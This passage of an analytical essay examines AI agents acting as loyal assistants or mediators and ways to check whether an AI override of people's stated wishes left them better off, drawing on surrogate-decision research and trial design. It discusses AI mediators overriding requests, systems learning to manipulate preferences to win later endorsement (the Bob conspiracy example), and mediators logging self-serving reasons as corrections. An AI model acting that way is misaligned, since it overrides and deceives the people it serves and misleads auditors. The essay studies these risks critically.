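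Better instructions and extra training reduced leaks only by increasing refusals, or reduced refusals only by increasing leaks. Li and Shi think this reflects a structural limit. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that argue over customers' bills, so he has a commercial interest in loyalty but also a good deal of practical experience with the problem.

This kind of loyalty mostly means following stated preferences, because the seller's instructions determine what counts as betraying her. But a friend of Darius might think it more loyal to insist on the brisket. So people who agree that an agent should be loyal can still disagree about whether it may override the person it serves.

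### Loyalty to several people

Interest in loyalty has spread beyond benchmarks. A Stanford brief in August 2026 proposed a duty of loyalty for AI agents, and the Financial Times reported in October that Anthropic had consulted law firms about norms for negotiation. Lawyers have long dealt with conflicting loyalties. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer can't represent both sides in the same lawsuit, even if both agree. A lawyer who mediates is a neutral third party, and the parties are not the lawyer's clients.

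Suppose one assistant serves both the seller of a used car, who would accept $12,000, and a buyer who would pay up to $14,000. Any price in between is good for both, but every extra $100 for the seller costs the buyer $100. An assistant loyal only to the seller would aim for $14,000, and one loyal only to the buyer would aim for $12,000. The shared assistant could split the difference, but then it would be following a rule about fairness rather than acting out of loyalty to either of them.

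American trust law requires a trustee with more than one beneficiary to be impartial and give due regard to their respective interests. This rules out favouritism, but it doesn't determine how much the trustee should pay a widow now and how much to keep for her children. An impartial assistant would have the same difficulty with Ana and Ben.

Parts of loyalty still make sense with several principals. The assistant can keep the seller's minimum from the buyer and the buyer's maximum from the seller, and it can avoid lying to either. It can also be loyal to all its principals against outsiders. For instance, if the company behind a shared assistant takes commission from restaurants, the assistant shouldn't let that affect where Darius and his colleagues order dinner. All four would want that protection, so it requires no trade-off between them. Human mediators offer something similar when they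 promise to be neutral.

PrincipalBench tests some of this. In some of its scenarios the agent assists a mediator or someone in human resources, and fails if it reveals what a third party said in confidence. But the agent still has one principal, so the benchmark can't show whether the agent would divide anything fairly.

### Designing everyone's agents together

Loyal agents can also leave the people they serve worse off. The computer scientists Omer Madmon and Moshe Tennenholtz propose having a mediator help design people's agents to promote social welfare, which is almost the opposite of a duty of loyalty.

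Suppose two researchers share a computing budget. Each can have an agent that grabs as much as possible or one that takes turns. Each pair of numbers is the first researcher's gain followed by the second's.

| | Second agent takes turns | Second agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| First agent takes turns | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First agent grabs | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each researcher gains more from an agent that grabs, whatever the other agent does. If both researchers have one, they gain 1 each when they could have gained 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and more loyalty doesn't solve it, because each agent is already doing the best it can for its own user.

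Tennenholtz had earlier studied mediators for such games with Dov Monderer. A mediator could offer to run both agents. If both researchers accept, the agents take turns. If only one accepts, that researcher's agent grabs, so a researcher who declines while the other accepts gains at most 1 instead of 3. Accepting is never worse than sending an agent that grabs, so both have good reason to accept, and neither has to trust the other.

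In this case, the mediator raises the total without overriding anyone, since both researchers get more of what they want and either can refuse. This is harder when people's claims are unequal. In the scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues built, the best plan for the group may leave one researcher's jobs unfinished all night so that more valuable work can run. That researcher might do better with an agent that grabs whatever it can, and would have no selfish reason to accept the mediator's design.

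The mediator could offer priority on another night, which would help if the group shares a budget regularly. Otherwise it has to impose the plan or rely on people's generosity. Darius offered to eat side dishes so that his colleagues could have a proper dinner. A designer who maximised the group's welfare might give side dishes to someone who hadn't offered, and that person could reasonably ask why their agent had agreed to it.

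## How to check whether an override made people better off

When a mediator goes against people's wishes, they may be told it was for their own good. That claim is hard to check because they never see what would have happened if the mediator had done as they asked. Medicine has long faced a related problem. When a patient is in a coma or has severe dementia, a surrogate, usually a relative, has to decide about treatment. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have been measuring how well surrogates predict what the patient would choose.

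### How well relatives predict

In the usual experiment, someone who can still make decisions reads about an imagined illness, such as a stroke that leaves them in a coma, and says whether they would want treatment. Their surrogate separately predicts the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs of people. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them, or when the two had already talked about treatment.

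*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies in which agreement between surrogates' predictions and patients' wishes ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. In one of them, from 1994, surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient made more accurate predictions.

A high score can also mean very little. In a study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted with 96 per cent accuracy whether 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so anyone who answered yes every time would have beaten the surrogates. A statistic called kappa allows for this:

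kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5 per cent of the time, so by chance they would agree in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1 per cent of cases. Kappa is therefore 0.009/0.049, or about 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

### Letting a computer predict

A very simple rule can predict patients' wishes as accurately as surrogates do. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a rule that assumes people want life-saving treatment only if it gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for surrogates in the same scenarios. Both scores are higher than the review's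 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographics, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and a third added more about each person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, but the best was right only 70.6 per cent of the time.

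Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to predict a patient's preferences by training a language model on material by or about that patient, rather than relying only on what similar people want. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes an early prototype that agreed with participants 86.7 per cent of the time. As the stroke study shows, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple guess would have done.

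### Substituted judgement and best interests

All these figures measure how well someone predicts a patient's choice, not whether that choice would be good for the patient. Legal systems differ over whether treatment should depend on what the patient would choose or on what would be good for them.

Most American states tell surrogates to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgement. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the decision-maker to act in the patient's best interests. They must consider the patient's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, but these don't automatically settle the matter unless the patient made a valid advance refusal that covers the treatment.

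Suppose a man once told his wife that he would never want dialysis, but his doctors think it would give him several good years. A surrogate using substituted judgement should refuse it. One deciding by his best interests should treat his remark as strong evidence, but could still approve the dialysis.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A surrogate who gets the factual question wrong has made a mistake but hasn't overridden the patient. The best-interests standard relies on estimated welfare, so it can lead a surrogate to override the patient's choice. Accuracy studies can't show whether such an override helps, because they count every departure from the patient's choice as an error. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*,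 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors, while the other five said they wouldn't use one because they decided by what was best for the patient.

### What each check can find

Most people who use a mediator can answer questions, so there are more ways to check an override than there are when a doctor treats an unconscious patient.

One way to check an override is to compare it with the person's considered choice. Suppose the system gives Ben fewer late shifts than he asked for. An interviewer could show him the system's forecast of how tired he would be, without revealing what it had decided, and ask him again. If he now wants fewer, the system had spotted a misunderstanding, though it could have corrected this by asking him. If he still wants all the shifts he asked for, the override went against his considered choice.

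That check can't show whether his considered choice is good for him, and the choice may not last. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients unexpectedly changed their preferences about end-of-life care. If that many reversed a yes-or-no answer, and surrogates couldn't tell who would, the accuracy of predictions would fall from 68 per cent to 57 per cent. Other preferences seem steadier. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92 per cent of 530 people said that their description of how an AI model should behave, written about 22 months earlier, still represented their views. Seeing the old description may have made it easier to agree.

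Later endorsement is a party's judgement, after living with an outcome, that it was right for them. It can reflect things nobody knew beforehand, such as how much Ben enjoys having supper with his father. But Ben hasn't lived with the alternative. People may also not notice a loss, as the similar ratings for better and worse prices in Project Deal suggest. With patients, this check is often impossible. Earp and colleagues point out that some patients die, and that those who recover may no longer think as they did before they fell ill. They suggest comparing predictions based on earlier data with what people say shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover.

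Records of health, income or employment don't depend on what people say, so they can reveal harm to someone whose preferences have adapted to it. But they leave out a lot. If Ben sleeps better after an override but can't pay his rent, his sleep records alone will make the override look like a success.

Appeals and opt-outs show who objects strongly enough to act. If a third of the people a mediator overrides lodge an appeal, it should probably stop overriding them. A low number is harder to interpret. The food banks' appeals committee had never met by 2011, which could mean that the food banks were content or that appealing wasn't worth the trouble. And nobody can appeal an override they don't know about. A mediator's operator could ask a random sample of people who didn't appeal whether they knew about the override and knew they could object.

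People can also consent in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state on an advance directive whether a surrogate or a statistical rule should decide for them. Ben could tell the system in January to ignore any request for more than ten late shifts a month. His consent answers much of the objection that the limit is paternalistic, but it doesn't show that the limit helps him, and he may want to withdraw it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. She and her assistant need to agree beforehand on how she can cancel the first instruction, perhaps by waiting a day.

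An outside auditor can check a mediator's reasons if the mediator logs them before anyone knows how things turned out. Each entry should include what the person asked for, what the mediator estimated, what it chose and whom the choice was meant to benefit. The auditor may then find overrides that the system recorded as corrections, or savings for the employer that it recorded as concern for Ben. A plausible reason may not be the real one, but the auditor can test it by running the software again, which is impossible with a human mediator. If the system logged that it refused Ben's late shifts for Ana's sake, the auditor can remove Ana from the case and see whether it still refuses them. Even if the logged reason is the real one, the mediator can still be wrong about what is good for Ben.

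### A randomised test

Unlike these checks, a randomised test can show what would have happened, on average, without the override. For each dispute, the mediator collects everyone's statements and works out two outcomes, one that follows the statements and one that includes any override it considers justified. If the two differ, a computer picks one at random for the parties. Three months later, an interviewer asks each party whether the outcome was right for them. The interviewer doesn't know which of the two outcomes the parties got.

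Suppose 60 per cent say yes when the mediator follows the statements, and the designers hope that allowing overrides will raise this to 70 per cent. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

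Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.7, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 people per group.

Two parties to the same dispute share a mediator and an outcome, so their answers tend to be related, and the second answer adds less information than one from a different dispute would. If the answers correlate at 0.2, the test needs 1.2 times as many people as it would if they were unrelated, or about 424 people (212 disputes) per group. If one party's gain is usually the other's loss, the correlation may be negative, and the test would need fewer people.

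The test needs far fewer people because it leaves out disputes in which the two outcomes are the same. If the outcomes differed in only one dispute out of five, including the other four would shrink a ten-point difference to two points, and each group would need about 9,300 people, even before allowing for people being in the same dispute.

Researchers should also report separately the answers of the people the mediator overrode. Ana may endorse a rota because Ben lost the shifts she wanted, but her endorsement doesn't show whether losing them was good for Ben. If the mediator overrides only one party in each dispute, a test of those parties' answers needs 353 disputes per group instead of 212.

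In experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and a computer then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Those who talked to an AI enjoyed it more if they had asked for one, although a language model rated the AI's messages equally empathetic whether or not they had. The researchers planned for only 64 people in each condition because they were looking for a difference of half a standard deviation. Detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation, would take more people.

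If Ben knows that the system overruled him, his answer may reflect how he feels about that as well as what he thinks of the rota. To test this, researchers could tell half of the people the mediator overrides that they were overruled, and tell the rest only at the end. The difference between the two groups' answers would give some idea of how much people mind being overruled, which is part of the k in the earlier rule. Everyone would have to agree to the test beforehand, and it would be defensible only for small decisions that are easy to reverse. People who volunteer may also mind being overruled less than most.

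### Who loses every time

Average endorsement can rise even if one person always loses. Suppose ten people each go through ten rotas and together endorse 70 of the 100 outcomes. Each person may have endorsed seven, or seven people may have endorsed everything and three nothing. Researchers can tell the difference only by following each person from one dispute to the next. If everyone independently had a 70 per cent chance of endorsing each rota, the chance that any of them would reject all ten would be about six in 100,000, so even one such person in a small firm is a reason to look more closely.

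The simple rule for patients is as accurate as surrogates overall, but it is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma. In one American survey, 75 per cent of adults said they would not want this. A wife might know that her husband would, but the rule doesn't take that into account.

The people who lose may also belong mostly to the same group. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, and notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. A predictor that learned mainly from white patients could do well on average and still advise against treatment that many Black patients want. Testing each group separately takes more people. The test needs about 1,765 people on each side to detect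 the same ten-point rise within a group that makes up a fifth of the participants.

### When the outcome changes what people want

Even a large and careful test can mislead if the override changes what people want. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70.1 per cent of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. Talking to an AI had this effect even on people who had asked for a human. They were more satisfied with the conversation than people who talked to humans, but otherwise mostly rated it no better. A company that had overridden their choice could have cited their new preference as proof that it was right.

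Participants may have simply learned that they like talking to the AI, since they found it more supportive than they had expected. But Shi and colleagues also report a four-week study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Among those told to discuss personal matters, the share who would choose an AI for such conversations rose by about 12 percentage points, and the share who would choose a human fell by about 10. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed impersonal topics. Learning about ChatGPT explains the rise better than the fall, since people learned nothing new about their friends from the conversations. These were survey answers, though, and may not match whom people really turn to.

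Randomly assigning people to be overridden or not removes part of the problem. If people come to like whatever they get, endorsement will rise in both groups, and the comparison is still fair if the rise is equal. The comparison is unfair if the mediator works harder to win people over after an override.

Carroll and colleagues explain how a system could learn to do that without anyone intending it. In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would score this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, and he then scores it at +100. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories three times, and leaving him alone would have scored zero.

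| Who judges the three occasions | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is on each occasion | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 |

Later endorsement corresponds to the last row, so a system trained to maximise later endorsement would learn to convert Bob. Judging the system by his original preferences would prevent this, but it can also keep people from changing for the better. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them when he started using it.

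They compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. The most cautious lets a system act only if every self the person might become would prefer that to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. If we apply this test to overrides, with doing what Ben says he wants as the default, Ben would have to approve of the override both beforehand and afterwards. But if Ben would approve beforehand once he knew the facts, the mediator can tell him the facts and let him change his request. The test would therefore rule out overriding anyone who understands the decision and still objects.

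Some outcomes change people so much that it isn't clear which self to ask. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that you can't know what being a parent is like until you are one, and that parenthood may also change what you care about. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of what our past, present and future selves value. Suppose Ben now scores the rota he asked for at 6 and the system's choice at 3, but after a year of free evenings would score them at 4 and 8. With equal weights, the system's choice comes out ahead, 5.5 to 5. If his present scores get 60 per cent of the weight, the rota he asked for comes out ahead, 5.2 to 5. Comparing Ben's present and future scores is also as difficult as comparing his scores with Ana's. His future scores may also depend on which rota he works, since a year of late shifts might lead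 him to prefer them.

Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that AI can't solve this problem. A model can use other parents' experiences to predict how much a woman would value parenthood, but then it relies on other people's values. Data about her, such as how often she watches videos of babies, only places her in a narrower group of similar people. If the model uses her own past choices instead, it relies on choices about other things. Villiger adds that even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle how much weight to give her present and future selves.

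The point about weights seems right, because no amount of data about her could supply them. The point about other people's values matters less for checking an override, since a prediction based on similar people can still be accurate. Many disputes don't involve changes this deep. Ben, for example, has worked late shifts before and knows what they are like. But a refugee choosing an unfamiliar town, or a father agreeing to see his children every other weekend, may find the result much harder to imagine.

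### Guarding against manufactured endorsement

An interviewer can question people before the outcome as well as after it. Beforehand, Ben could say which rota he wants, how sure he is, and whether he would trust his own judgement if he came to prefer free evenings. A year later he could reread his answers and explain what had changed his mind. The earlier Ben would probably have accepted it as a good reason if he says he hadn't realised how little his father was eating, but might not have if he says the system kept telling him he seemed happier. This method relies on Ben knowing why he changed his mind, and people often don't.

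A test can also separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of the mediator's persuasion. Half of the people in each group would only be told the decision, and the other half would talk it over with the mediator. If overrides raise endorsement only among those who talk to the mediator, the conversation probably caused the rise. The test would need roughly 2,800 people, about four times as many as the original comparison, to detect that overrides raise endorsement by ten points more among those who talk to the mediator.

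Judges whom the mediator can't influence, such as carers in similar jobs who have never used the system, could also compare the two rotas without knowing which one Ben got. They could notice if the mediator had talked him into something most carers would hate. But they would bring their own tastes, as the patient people in Cologne did when they limited other people's choices. Their verdict is one more estimate of Ben's welfare, so it can't simply replace his own. They are more useful for checking facts, such as whether the mediator hid an option or made a false claim.

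*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system influences a person's preferences. It compares how those preferences develop under the system with how they would have developed under a baseline, and caps both the change at each step and the total over time. People in the test who never talk to the mediator could provide the baseline. But a cap treats good and bad influence alike. It could stop a mediator from telling a frightened wife what a court would probably award her, because that may greatly change what she asks for in one afternoon.

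The mediator's operators should also avoid using the endorsement survey's results to train it. If it is rewarded for endorsement, a higher score may mean only that it has become more persuasive.

Even with these precautions, the outcome itself can change what people value. If Ben spends a year of evenings with his father, he may come to value them above the overtime without anyone persuading him. His endorsement would be sincere, well informed and good evidence that he is now glad of the rota. But he might still have needed the money when he asked for the overtime, and he would have had good reason to object when the system refused.
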